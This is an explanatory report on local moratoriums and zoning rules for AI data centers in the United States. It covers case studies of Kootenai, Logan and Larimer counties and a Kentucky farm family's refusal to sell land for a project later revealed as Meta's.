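# Local data center moratoriums and community opposition around the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

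## How a county approves or pauses a data center

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States, a developer usually needs permission from a county, city or town to build one. Since early 2025, a growing number of those governments have stopped taking applications while they write new rules. Three news items from the last week of March 2026 give an idea of how far the opposition had spread.

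On March 24, Fox News published *Kentucky family says it turned down $26M from AI giant* (Heckman, 2026), which reported that Ida Huddleston and her family had refused $26 million for about half of their 1,200 acres near Maysville. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centers nationwide. On March 27, the public radio story *Some Mountain West counties impose moratoriums on data centers* (KUNR, 2026) reported on the pauses that Kootenai County in Idaho and Logan and Larimer counties in Colorado had adopted before the bill existed.

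The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws on the safety of AI products, the sharing of AI's economic gains with workers, and the effects of data centers on power bills, the environment and nearby communities. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

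A county pause is far more limited. It takes effect only when the developer needs a local permit, and by then the project may be more than a year old.

### What a data center needs

Developers compare sites on grid capacity, water, fiber-optic connections, land cost, taxes and permitting speed, according to *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Heckman cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's figure of 224 acres for the average data center land deal, more than double the 2022 average.

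Electricity is harder to find than land. Developers give the most power a data center can draw at once in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. An average American home uses a little under 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 1.25 kilowatts. At full draw, a 20 MW data center therefore uses about as much power as 16,000 homes, a 100 MW one as much as 80,000, and a 1,000 MW campus as much as 800,000. The federal bill uses 20 MW as one of its thresholds. "Hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind used by companies such as Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, often draw hundreds of megawatts. In 2025 a company proposed a 600 MW project with eight buildings on 267 acres of agricultural land in Oldham County, Kentucky (Louisville Public Media, 2025). A 1,000 MW campus would exceed the combined capacity of Utah's 48 operating data centers, which is just over 920 MW according to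 a briefing on the Utah Legislature's website.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating water, which is then lost to the local supply. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid, so it uses less water on site, but it often uses more electricity.

Few zoning codes have a category that fits a hyperscale data center. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of more than 200 local pauses on data centers and energy projects, describes hyperscale buildings of 250,000 square feet or more that draw 200 to 400 watts per square foot. At 250,000 square feet, that is 50 to 100 MW. The cooling equipment and generators make noise around the clock, yet the finished facility may employ only 50 to 150 people. It is not quite a warehouse, an office or a light factory, and Bommarito found that local governments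 cited this gap in the code more often than any other reason for a pause.

### From land option to construction

Most of the early work happens in private. A developer or its intermediary offers to buy an option from a landowner, a contract that gives the developer the right, but not the duty, to buy the land at an agreed price by a certain date. Options let a developer hold several sites while working out which is best. The landowner may not learn who the buyer is. The men who came to Ida Huddleston's door described their client only as a "Fortune 100 company", and another Kentucky farmer would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to find out more, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers increasingly rejecting data center bids for land* (2026).

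A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids its signers, including local officials, to reveal who is behind a project or what it is. The AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* found that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with a built, approved or proposed data center had an NDA. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reported that developers of four of the state's seven major projects used NDAs, so some officials knew of a project more than a year in advance.

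Developers have an ordinary business reason for secrecy, since announcing a site early invites rivals and higher land prices. But when a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) covers a project's water and power use as well as its price, residents have no basis for judging the project. Many participants at roundtables held by Tyndall and colleagues blamed NDAs for local distrust. In August, Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against such agreements, mostly without success so far. Business groups oppose the bills.

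While assembling land, the developer also asks the electric utility how much power it can supply, when and at what cost. These talks are usually confidential too. The resulting contract is largely a matter for state utility regulators. Michigan regulators, for example, approved terms for one utility's customers above 100 MW that include 15-year contracts, exit fees and a minimum charge based on 80 percent of demand. Residents can follow and comment on such filings, but the county board does not decide them.

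The project normally becomes public when the developer asks for land use approval. How much say residents then have depends on the site's zoning. If the code allows data centers there "by right", planning staff check the application against the code and issue the permit, often without a hearing. If the code makes a data center a conditional use, the county holds a public hearing, decides case by case whether to grant a permit, and can attach conditions. If the zoning doesn't allow data centers at all, as is usually the case for farmland, the developer must ask for a rezoning.

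In a typical rezoning, the county's planning commission, an advisory panel, reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and then the elected commissioners vote. As of June 2026, the planning commission in Uinta County, Wyoming, had recommended a data center called Prometheus, but the county commissioners had not yet voted (Utah Public Radio, *Data center proposals in Utah are controversial. What about in neighboring states?*, 2026).

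Residents have the most influence at these hearings. Nearly 900 people came to one in Monroe County, Georgia, before the county adopted its pause. Residents in Oldham County objected to a project there, and the developer announced a smaller one on a different site before the county had decided.

State and local governments both set tax terms. Heckman counts about 40 states that offer incentives to attract data centers, and a state exemption applies without any local vote. A county may add its own tax break or negotiate a community benefits agreement, in which the developer promises benefits such as local hiring, parks or worker training. Residents can press their commissioners on these local terms. Construction then takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tyndall and colleagues, and there is little left for a hearing to decide once it begins.

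### What a moratorium does

A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting, approving or building a type of project, to give the government time to study it and write rules. The local elected body (county commissioners, a city council or a township board) adopts it either by temporarily amending the zoning code or by using the police power, the general authority of government to protect public health, safety and welfare. Using the police power takes fewer steps, but a court may strike down the moratorium if it decides that the measure was really a zoning change adopted without the required review and hearing.

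State law may also provide both an emergency moratorium and an ordinary one. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Emergency ordinances and moratoriums*, a county board that finds an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, and gives its reasons in writing, can act on short notice and without its planning commission. The moratorium can last up to 182 days, and the board must wait a year before imposing the same one again. The Idaho Legislature's *Interim ordinances and moratoriums* covers the ordinary kind, which can last up to a year. It requires full notice and a hearing, and the county must be preparing a land use plan or an amendment to one. The board must also find imminent peril, which seems a high bar for something the statute treats as routine. To keep restrictions in place after that year, the county needs a regular ordinance.

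Nationally, moratoriums most often last six months or one year, and the median in Bommarito's collection is 365 days. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* lists pauses as short as 60 days, in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and as long as nearly three years, in Harvey County, Kansas, where the pause runs to the end of 2028.

During a pause, county staff mostly do research and draft rules. Larimer County, Colorado, adopted a pause in January 2026 and, after a hearing in February, extended it to August 25. Its land use code did not mention data centers, and nobody had applied to build one. Staff began researching practices elsewhere, reading state and federal proposals, surveying residents, and drafting definitions and standards for water, power, noise and location. The county is not accepting new applications until they finish.

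This work is also the county's legal defense. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take, and landowners have argued that a freeze on building is a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which concerned a 32-month freeze near Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a temporary freeze does not automatically count as one. Courts must weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action in each case. The majority added that pauses of more than a year deserve special skepticism. Minnesota's highest court ruled in 1976 that a moratorium is valid only if the government acts in good faith and conducts its study promptly, so a board that adopts a pause and then does nothing loses its best argument.

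### Exemptions and vested rights

Moratoriums generally don't affect existing data centers. DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped accepting, granting or denying applications for 100 days in 2025, but its resolution let lawful data centers continue to operate. Some pauses apply only to projects above a certain size. According to S&P Global (2026), Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause in 2026 for projects above 25 MW that did not yet have building permits.

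Many moratoriums are not drafted this carefully. Of the 348 moratorium texts on data centers and energy projects that Bommarito analyzed, about 77 percent contain no exemptions and 59 percent do not define the use they pause.

The omission matters because a developer may have a vested right, a legal protection against later changes in the rules. States differ on when a developer gets this right. In some, a complete application is enough, according to the law firm Vorys. Others require an issued permit, or an approval plus substantial spending in good-faith reliance on it. Data center developers spend heavily on land and engineering long before they break ground, so the state's rule can determine whether a pause applies to a project.

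Utah is an early-vesting state. Under the Utah Legislature's *Administration of Land Use, Development, and Management Provisions* (2025), a developer who files a complete application and pays the fees is entitled to a decision under the rules in force that day. This doesn't apply if the county finds in writing that approval would jeopardize a compelling public interest, or if it had formally begun changing its rules before the application came in. In the second case, the county must process the application anyway if 180 days pass without a new rule that forbids the project. Iron County's pause of May 2026 followed the same logic. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Utah's Emerging Framework for Responsible Data Center Development* (2026), an application that was already complete went ahead, while an incomplete one had to wait.

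### How a pause ends

A moratorium is meant to end with new rules. Mason, Michigan, created a zoning district for technology projects less than five weeks into a 90-day moratorium, then lifted the pause. A government that is not ready can extend its moratorium where state law allows, usually by explaining what it has done so far and why it needs more time. DeKalb County has extended its 100-day moratorium several times, and each extension weakens its legal position. If a moratorium expires before a county adopts new rules, the old code applies again and developers can file under it.

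The law firm WilmerHale points out in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* that the new rules may matter more to a developer than the months lost to a pause. Setbacks, noise limits and water conditions will govern every later project in the county.

Unlike a moratorium, a permanent ban has no end date, and a county must go through the full process of amending its zoning code to adopt one. Bans are rare. Deseret News (2026) cites a tracker that listed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums and four with permanent bans in April 2026. A moratorium can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, started with a one-year moratorium on data centers above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet, an example that the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends to other towns.

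A moratorium applies to every data center of the kind it covers, without deciding the merits of any of them. When commissioners instead deny a rezoning or a conditional use permit, they rule on one application, and the next developer can file under the same code. Boards have reason to keep the two actions separate, because a moratorium that appears meant to block one company is easier to challenge in court.

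### Why the answer depends on the state

Counties have only the powers their state gives them. Roughly 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government may do only what the state has authorized, expressly or by necessary implication. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two, with home rule for cities and Dillon's Rule for counties or townships. Bommarito counts 13 states with statutes that expressly allow moratoriums. Idaho's statute allows a moratorium of up to a year under the ordinary procedure, while Utah limits temporary land use rules to 180 days.

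Local governments in Virginia and Pennsylvania cannot adopt a moratorium because courts there have ruled that zoning laws do not give them that power. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, instead ended by-right approval and made data centers a conditional use. This slows projects and gives residents a hearing but does not stop applications. West Virginia went further in 2025 and barred local governments from restricting data centers by ordinance.

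Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning power. Commissioners in Hood County twice declined to adopt a pause after lawyers questioned the county's authority to do so, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). Hill County's commissioners adopted one anyway and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued.

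## The first Mountain West pauses: Kootenai, Logan and Larimer counties

Kootenai County had a stronger legal basis for a pause under Idaho law than Hill County had under Texas law. Commissioners in Kootenai, which lies in the Idaho Panhandle on the Washington border, used the state's emergency procedure to stop data center applications on March 11, 2025, a year before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. In Colorado, Logan County adopted a pause in October 2025 and Larimer County did so in January 2026.

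As far as the records show, no developer had filed an application in any of the three counties. But the commissioners wanted different things from a pause. Kootenai's commissioners hoped to keep data centers out altogether, while Logan's hoped to attract one. In Larimer, more people were asking about building data centers, and the commissioners wanted time to write rules.

### Kootenai County

The Rathdrum Prairie Aquifer, under part of Kootenai County, belongs to a larger aquifer that extends into Spokane County, Washington. More than 600,000 people in the two counties have no other source of drinking water, and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency designated it a sole source aquifer in 1978. The water is clean enough to use without treatment, according to the University of Idaho's *Kootenai County Takes Action to Protect Ground Water*.

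The county had used its emergency powers before to protect the aquifer. From 1977, a regional health rule limited septic systems above it to one dwelling per five acres. When that rule was about to expire in 2022, the commissioners passed an emergency ordinance that kept the same limit.

In early 2025 Kootenai County's community development director learned that developers were interested in land above the aquifer. The county's *Emergency Moratorium* (2025) describes a typical data center as using between 500,000 and five million gallons of water a day and up to 100 MW of electricity, often in a building of at least a million square feet. It also lists up to 1,600 construction workers and 200 permanent employees, apparently as a burden on roads and parking, since traffic was among the commissioners' concerns. The commissioners concluded that all this amounted to the "imminent peril" that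 Idaho law requires.

Nobody had submitted a design, so these figures are for data centers in general, and some of the assumptions are shaky. For example, the commissioners assumed that a data center discharges about as much wastewater as it draws in water. That can't be right for evaporative cooling, where much of the water leaves as vapor. But the case for a pause didn't depend on exact numbers, because a very large number of people relied on one aquifer and the county had not yet decided which zones were suitable for data centers.

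The moratorium stopped the county from receiving, processing or approving building and development permits for data centers. It exempted permits already issued and building permit applications already complete. Its definition of a data center had no minimum size and covered any "facility or portion of a facility" with networked computers for remote storage and processing of data, so it could arguably have included a server room in an office building.

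The commissioners set the moratorium at the legal maximum of 182 days and backdated it to February 27. Backdating presumably kept a developer from rushing in an application during the 12 days before the vote, but it also left some doubt about when the pause ended. Counting from adoption gives September 9, 2025, the approximate date in the tracker page *Idaho Moratoria* (2026). Billingham (2025) reported in *Avoiding AI*, for Spokane Public Radio, that the pause expired at the end of August, which fits the August 28 date obtained by counting from February 27.

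Either way, the county could not adopt the same emergency moratorium again for a year. The commissioners instead passed Ordinance 620, which the county published in early October. It bars data centers from the Commercial zone and from land over the aquifer in any zone, and allows them in the Light Industrial and Industrial zones only with a conditional use permit. It also added standards for data centers and requirements for applications.

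Commissioner Leslie Duncan described the ordinance as a stopgap. She said the commissioners wanted to make building a data center as difficult as possible until they could pass a permanent ban, Billingham reported. Her colleague Marc Eberlein said that people move to North Idaho for its trees, lawns and water, and that a data center there would be "a travesty". Nearly an hour of public comment also showed strong opposition. David Callahan, the community development director, presented the other side, saying that data centers had brought Loudoun County, Virginia, as much as $890 million in tax revenue in a single year.

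The county had not adopted the full ban by March 2026. Duncan, who objects to a national pause because it would take away local control, said that month that the county's rules were the ban over the aquifer and the conditional use permit requirement, according to the Mountain West News Bureau. These rules apply only to unincorporated land. Cities such as Coeur d'Alene and Hayden set their own, so the county can't stop a city above the aquifer from approving a data center.

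### Logan County

Logan County has about 20,000 people, and most of its land is wheat fields and pasture. Its main town, Sterling, is about 130 miles northeast of Denver. In July 2025, three months before its pause, the county was advertising for data centers. Kaiser (2025) announced in *LandGate® spurs data center development in rural Colorado County and beyond* that the county had released a statement of support for such projects. LandGate, a company that markets land for energy and infrastructure, had helped the county release the statement.

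Granite Renewables, a New York developer, began visiting county officials in late summer. According to *Massive Data Center Slated for Northeastern Colorado?* (Best, 2025), people in Sterling were talking about a 4,000-acre project that would need up to 2,000 MW. By comparison, demand on Colorado Springs' entire municipal utility peaked at a little more than 1,000 MW in July 2024. Solar panels and batteries would presumably cover much of the land, and gas generators would also supply power. A local economic development official estimated that the project would bring $15 billion in investment, up to 1,000 construction jobs and 50 to 100 permanent jobs.

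Commissioner Mike Brownell told Best that the board had no idea anyone was considering data centers in the area until it began discussing a moratorium on solar farms. His account is hard to reconcile with the July statement, unless that statement was general promotion and not about a specific project. The county already wanted to revise its solar and wind rules and had not finished its battery rules, and in October the commissioners added data centers to the list.

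The county planner, Rob Quint, expected the data center rules to take longest because he had found no Colorado regulations to copy. He planned to consult Laramie County, Wyoming, where Cheyenne already had large data centers. Government Technology's *Logan County, Colo., Pauses Future Energy, Data Center Projects*, a reprint from Sterling's newspaper, reported that Brownell asked whether a three-month pause would be too long. Quint thought not, and the county attorney suggested six months, since the board could lift the pause early if the rules were ready. Brownell later told Best that the commissioners had originally been thinking of 60 days.

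The board voted 3–0 on October 21, 2025, to approve Resolution 2025-25, which stopped the county from issuing permits for data centers, battery storage, community solar gardens and wind power for 180 days. Several employees of NextEra Energy, a large developer of wind and solar farms, attended the meeting. A speaker from the group The Western Way urged the board to set a shorter deadline, and an economic development official read a letter in support of data centers. Commissioner Jim Santomaso stressed that the board was "not anti-development of anything", according to the minutes (Logan County, 2025). He promised that the board would lift the pause in stages as it finished each set of rules, starting with data centers and batteries.

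Even a short pause worried the county's economic development director, Trae Miller, who told Best that it sent "a negative message to the market". At the October meeting, Commissioner Jim Yahn said the county wanted the development but did not want to regret in ten years having done "something in haste". He was particularly concerned about electricity prices for farmers and building near the area's Minuteman missile silos.

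The data center rules, Resolution 2026-5, took effect on February 17, 2026. That was 119 days after the vote and about two months before the pause would have expired. The board lifted the pause because the rules were ready. Logan County's *Battery Energy Storage System (BESS) Regulations* (2026) and *Solar Energy Facility Regulations* (2026) took effect on the same day.

Any data center of 1 MW or more now needs a special use permit from the county. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Data Centers in Colorado* (2026) describes what a developer must supply:

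- a detailed site plan, with studies of soil, erosion and flooding and plans for water supply and waste
- an analysis of how the project would affect county services and facilities, compared with conditions before it
- a wildlife plan for state and federal agencies to review, with no construction in critical habitat unless the commissioners approve measures to limit the harm
- notice to every property owner within a mile of the project and to owners of mineral rights beneath it
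- a road use agreement and liability insurance

The developer must also send its plans to the U.S. Department of War. Spencer Fane's lawyers found this curious because the county has no active military installation. Yahn's worry about the missile silos probably explains the requirement.

These rules mostly require information. None of the requirements that Spencer Fane lists caps a data center's size, forbids a type of cooling or sets aside part of the county, so a 2,000 MW project could still get a permit if the commissioners were satisfied with the studies. The firm nevertheless calls the rules some of the most comprehensive in Colorado and expects other counties to copy them, which it considers ominous for developers. Colorado Counties, Inc., an association of the state's county governments, offers Logan's rules as its only data center example in *Sample Regulations by County*.

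### Larimer County

Commissioners in Larimer County, home to Fort Collins, adopted a 30-day pause on January 27, 2026. At a hearing on February 9, they voted 3–0 to extend it to August 25. Staff told them that inquiries about data centers had gone up, according to Citizen Portal's *Larimer County extends temporary moratorium on data centers to Aug. 25, 2026*. On July 13, the commissioners extended the pause again, to February 25, 2027, which would bring its total length to almost 13 months.

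Larimer County staff were studying water, power, noise, zoning, heat and appearance, according to the project's public page, *Data Center Regulations*. The pause applies to new applications for "large-scale" or "industrial-scale" computing on unincorporated land, so it does not cover Fort Collins or other cities.

Staff also ran a public survey until June 12, which drew more than 7,000 responses, according to *Larimer County tackling data center rules by listening to the public* (Booth and Lenz, 2026). Of the 6,677 people who answered a question on whether they would support a data center in the county, 94 percent said no, 4 percent were unsure and 2 percent said yes. People with strong views are the most likely to fill in a survey like this, so the share of all residents who are opposed may well be lower, though it would have to be much lower to fall below a majority.

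By late October, Larimer County staff had drafted rules for data centers. The most detailed account is The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026). The site uses AI to generate its articles from public records, and its *Larimer County Board of County Commissioners work session* (2026) links to the county's recording and agenda for October 26. At that session, the commissioners told staff they were comfortable publishing the draft for comment.

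The draft would ban any data center with a peak draw of 30 MW or more, everywhere on the county's unincorporated land and with no end date. By the measure used earlier, 30 MW is the average draw of about 24,000 homes, so the ban would exclude every hyperscale project. Smaller facilities fall into three tiers:

| Peak power | Where the draft would allow it |
|---|---|
| Under 1 MW | As an accessory to another use, in several commercial, mixed-use and industrial zones |
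| 1 MW to under 10 MW | Light and heavy industrial zones, after an administrative special review |
| 10 MW to under 30 MW | Light and heavy industrial zones, after a special review |

Data centers could not be built in 100-year floodplains or within 1,000 feet of homes, schools, hospitals, parks, trails or conservation land, among other places. In the planning area around Estes Park, the county would allow only the smallest tier of data center.

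The draft bans evaporative cooling to limit water use and requires feasibility studies and monitoring reports. Staff also presented a requirement that facilities use at least 80 percent renewable energy and not rely on nonrenewable generation as their primary source. They said a data center on an existing utility's grid would be subject to that utility's mix of power sources, which makes the 80 percent requirement less firm. Booth and Lenz reported that the draft is less specific on technical matters than other counties' rules because the technology is changing so quickly. This leaves developers some freedom in how to meet the requirements.

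The county has little power over electricity bills, a major concern in the survey. Its draft would require developers to report possible effects on utility customers, but staff said the county could not enforce protections for those customers. Commissioner John Kefalas asked whether the draft would require or encourage community benefits to offset higher bills. A staff member pointed to proposed state legislation that would require such benefits, but only from data centers above 30 MW, which the county's draft would already forbid. According to Spencer Fane, Colorado legislators rejected two data center bills in 2026, one offering tax breaks and one that would have made data centers above 30 MW pay for the grid infrastructure they need.

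In early November 2026, Larimer County's pause was still in effect and its rules were still in draft. The schedule called for comments by November 24, a revised draft on December 9, a planning commission hearing on December 16 and a commissioners' hearing on January 11, 2027. The commissioners' hearing would fall 45 days before the pause expires.

### Rules, delay and stopped projects

| | Kootenai County, Idaho | Logan County, Colorado | Larimer County, Colorado |
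|---|---|---|---|
| Date adopted | March 11, 2025, backdated to February 27 | October 21, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
| Length | 182 days | 180 days, lifted after 119 | 30 days, then extended to August 25, 2026, and to February 25, 2027 |
| Trigger | Developers' interest in land above the aquifer | Outdated or missing rules, and talk of a 2,000 MW project | No data center rules, and more inquiries |
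| Exemptions | Issued permits and complete building permit applications | None in the minutes of the vote | Anything below "large-scale" or "industrial-scale" computing |
| Resulting rules | No data centers over the aquifer or in the Commercial zone; conditional use permit in industrial zones | Special use permit and impact studies for 1 MW or more | Draft only: ban at 30 MW and above, limits on smaller ones |

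Kootenai has a Republican majority, most Logan voters supported Donald Trump in 2024, and Larimer is politically split, according to the Mountain West News Bureau, whose reporter wrote that the idea of a moratorium appeared to have crossed party lines. Although Kootenai and Logan both lean Republican, Kootenai's board was working toward a total ban while Logan's prepared for a project more than 60 times the size Larimer's draft would allow. Water and the prospect of investment explain this difference better than party does. Kootenai's commissioners were protecting the only drinking water source of a large population. Logan's had seen wind farms add about $2.5 million a year to the county's tax base, and the new project was worth billions.

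The pauses in Kootenai and Logan counties led to rules within about seven months, and Logan adopted its rules in only four. Larimer has taken longer, but it has surveyed thousands of residents and drafted the strictest size limits of the three. If its commissioners adopt the draft on January 11, they will act just before the pause passes one year. The Supreme Court has advised extra skepticism toward pauses longer than that.

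A county can also write rules without a pause. The tracker page *Colorado Moratoria* (2026) did not list Weld County, Larimer's eastern neighbor, among the state's pauses in April 2026. That same month, Weld's commissioners adopted data center rules that require proof of water and power, limit noise at the property line and keep data centers out of agricultural zones. A moratorium prevents developers from filing under the old code and claiming a vested right while staff write new rules. That protection was useful in Larimer and Kootenai, where developers were already asking questions, and it burdened developers little because none had an application pending.

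None of the three pauses stopped a project, as far as the records show. *Idaho Moratoria* names no project that the Kootenai pause affected, only inquiries, and Larimer County says it has received no application for a specific site. Logan came closest to stopping one, but Granite Renewables had not formally proposed its project when Best wrote in December 2025, and the county reopened to applications two months later. Some developers may have read about a pause and looked elsewhere, which county records would not show.

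The permanent rules will probably matter more than the pauses. Developers who had asked about land above the Rathdrum Prairie Aquifer can no longer build there unless a city approves the project, and Larimer County's draft would permanently bar large campuses from unincorporated land.

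## Landowners who refused to sell, and the Mason County project

Mason County, Kentucky, has about 17,000 people and lies on the Ohio River. Its officials helped a developer look for land while the three Mountain West counties paused data centers. Several families refused to sell, including Ida Huddleston and her daughter, and the project went ahead on other people's land. In October 2026 the county approved a 40-year tax break for the buyer, which turned out to be Meta.

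### The first offers

County officials began approaching landowners in the fall of 2024. By July 2025 they had encouraged at least seven owners across a 5,000-acre area outside Maysville to sell, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land*. About 30 farmers and landowners met in a neighbor's garage that month to compare what they had heard, but nobody was sure what the development was or who was behind it.

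Tim Grosser, a doctor, and his son Andy, an engineer, raise about 40 cattle on 250 acres near the river. Tim has owned the farm for more than 30 years, and Andy has built a house on it. *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom* (Niemeyer, 2025) reports that the family turned down repeated requests for an option on the land from the local economic development director and from Owen McNeill, the county's judge-executive (its top elected official). The offer in March 2025 was $35,000 an acre. Andy Grosser said the family was pressed to answer within about five days, according to LEX 18's *Mason County family offered almost $8M for farm*.

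At that price, 250 acres would come to $8.75 million, a little more than the television station's figure. Farm Policy News quotes a report that Tim Grosser turned down $10 million in November, so the offer may have gone up. The company eventually told him to name any price, and he still refused.

Officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and wanted the Grossers to sign one too, but the Grossers refused. McNeill told Niemeyer that companies this large won't talk to a county that won't sign one. At a meeting in July 2025, he said any community that hadn't spoken to data center developers either had no economic development director or "isn't even in the game", according to Maysville's newspaper, the Ledger Independent.

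Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank critical of these agreements, argued that a county loses its bargaining power when it negotiates in secret. A rival developer can't offer to use less water or pay more of its own electricity costs if it doesn't know about the negotiations. McNeill rejected this argument because he thought no competitor would bring more jobs or fit better with the local schools. Residents couldn't check his claim because they didn't know which companies he was comparing.

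By August 2025 a group called We Are Mason County was holding meetings and asking for transparency and regulation. Residents learned how large the project was when they found an application for 2.2 gigawatts (2,200 MW) of power in public records, according to Moneywise's *Kentucky farming family rejects $26M offer from mystery data center giant*. By the measure used earlier, that is the average draw of about 1.76 million homes, roughly the number of households in Kentucky.

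### The $26 million refusal

Ida Huddleston, who is 82, has lived on her farm since she was 16. She and her late husband built a log home there and raised their children in it. In the spring of 2025 (April according to Heckman, May according to the Guardian), men came to her door wanting her land and that of her daughter, Delsia Bare. LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues* gives each woman's acreage and price. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, puts the going rate for local farmland at about $6,000 an acre.

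| Owner | Acres | Offer per acre | Total offer | Value at $6,000 an acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Huddleston | 71 | $60,000 | $4.26 million | $0.43 million |
| Delsia Bare | 463 | $48,000 | $22.22 million | $2.78 million |
| Together | 534 | about $49,600 on average | $26.48 million | $3.20 million |

The combined offer was therefore a little over eight times the local price. Moneywise and HotHardware's *Kentucky Woman Turns Down $26 Million AI Data Center Cash For Farm* both say about ten times, which is correct only for Huddleston's 71 acres. HotHardware's figure of roughly 600 acres looks like half of the family's 1,200, rounded. The Guardian, as quoted by Farm Policy News, reported more than $33 million for 650 acres, or about $51,000 an acre. That is close to the average in the table, so the reports probably differ on how much land the offer covered, not on the price per acre.

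Bare signed a contract to sell and then backed out, as she later told People magazine, although HotHardware and Moneywise both wrongly say that there was no hesitation. Gioino reports that Bare feared the company might invoke eminent domain and felt pressured by developers who wouldn't identify themselves. She withdrew after her mother said she did not want to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026).

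Eminent domain lets governments and some utilities take private land for public use if they pay the owner. A technology company normally can't use it on its own. But Bare didn't know who the company was, and she saw that county officials were asking her neighbors to sell.

She is staying partly because of family history. Her grandfather and great-grandfather grew wheat on the land during the Depression, and she says that as long as it feeds her, nothing can destroy her. She also objected to the secrecy about the buyer, telling LEX 18 that the buyer's identity is "a major player" in deciding what to do with the rest of your life. Huddleston called the approaches "mind harassment" and the promised jobs a scam. Both women cited reports of water shortages and contaminated groundwater near data centers elsewhere.

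### The county's case

McNeill hoped the project would reverse the county's population decline. He compared it to the Browning Manufacturing plant, which had supported Maysville families in the 20th century. Officials expected 400 jobs paying an average of $80,000, according to WEKU's *Mason County official says data center could bring 400 jobs averaging $80,000* (2025). That was nearly double the county's normal base salary. They also expected better drinking water infrastructure, support for schools and much more property tax revenue.

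Tyler McHugh, the economic development director, responded to complaints about data centers elsewhere by saying that many of those projects came from speculative developers who did not intend to own what they built. He told the county's elected board in August 2025 that this buyer was "the end user", according to the Ledger Independent. He and McNeill said they had commitments to limit noise, take most of the water from the Ohio River and pay for roads, sewers and other infrastructure.

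Bare guessed that the finished campus would employ no more than 50 people. In its rezoning application, the developer expected about 300 workers with badges, only 100 of them full-time employees, according to the Ledger Independent's *Zoning request made public for hyperscale data center project in Mason County*. Many of the others would presumably be contractors. In October 2026, the county was still projecting at least 400 permanent jobs. At $80,000 each, 400 jobs would mean $32 million a year in wages, and 100 would mean $8 million.

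### Hearings and the rezoning

The county wrote rules for data centers before it rezoned any land for one. Dozens of residents spoke at a planning commission hearing in December 2025, according to Forward Kentucky. In early February the commission approved the draft rules 5–1, the Cincinnati television station WCPO reported in *'I'm feeling more disappointment'*. The fiscal court, the county's elected governing board, adopted them later that month, according to WEKU's *Mason County officials approve ordinance* (2026). One late change raised the minimum distance from homes to 750 feet, up from 500.

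On March 12, 2026, the city of Maysville published the application to rezone about 28 agricultural parcels, totaling 2,080 acres, for industry. The plan included six data center buildings, nine substations and six water tanks, and construction would disturb about 1,350 acres. According to the application, closed-loop cooling would consume "zero water for cooling during normal operations". The application listed the local water district and the city as the water sources, though officials had earlier said that most of the water would come from the river.

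The planning commission opened two nights of hearings on March 25, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. Tanner Nichols, the developer's attorney, listed up to $40 million in water and wastewater improvements, $15 million for roads, $500 million in electrical infrastructure and up to 2,000 construction jobs. Hank Graddy, an attorney for the opponents, asked him to name the company. Nichols said they were "not doing that at this time," WCPO reported.

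Graddy also argued that the application was defective because the listed applicant was the local Industrial Development Authority, not the company that wanted the land. On March 26, We Are Mason County sued the fiscal court, the planning commission and the zoning administrator. According to the Ledger Independent's *JPC fails to make rezoning recommendation for data center project*, the group's main arguments were that the county's comprehensive plan, which is supposed to guide its zoning, doesn't mention data centers, and that the data center ordinance doesn't protect prime farmland even though the plan calls for protecting it.

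The commission recommended the rezoning anyway on April 1, voting 4–1 with one abstention. Commissioner Kirby Rosser, who voted no, had questioned whether it was wise to proceed when the lawsuit disputed who the legal applicant was. The members voted immediately after discussing the matter in closed session, according to WCPO's *Maysville data center proposal moves toward final approval despite lawsuit*.

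The fiscal court gave final approval to the rezoning on May 22, 2026. At that meeting, Graddy asked where the benefits to Mason County were put in writing. A spokesperson for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which runs the power plant near the site, said the project offered well-paying jobs and a tax base for schools, roads and medical services, as Snyder (2026) reported in *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction*. The data center company still hadn't committed to build.

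The court set a hearing in the lawsuit for June 26. It appears not to have ruled by the time the county signed its agreements with Meta in October.

### Meta's tax deal

On October 13, 2026, the fiscal court voted unanimously for three agreements with Meta. *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (Swartsell, 2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements had hidden the company's name for almost two years. By October, the site had grown to 2,900 acres. The May vote had rezoned only 2,080, so Meta may need another rezoning to build on the rest.

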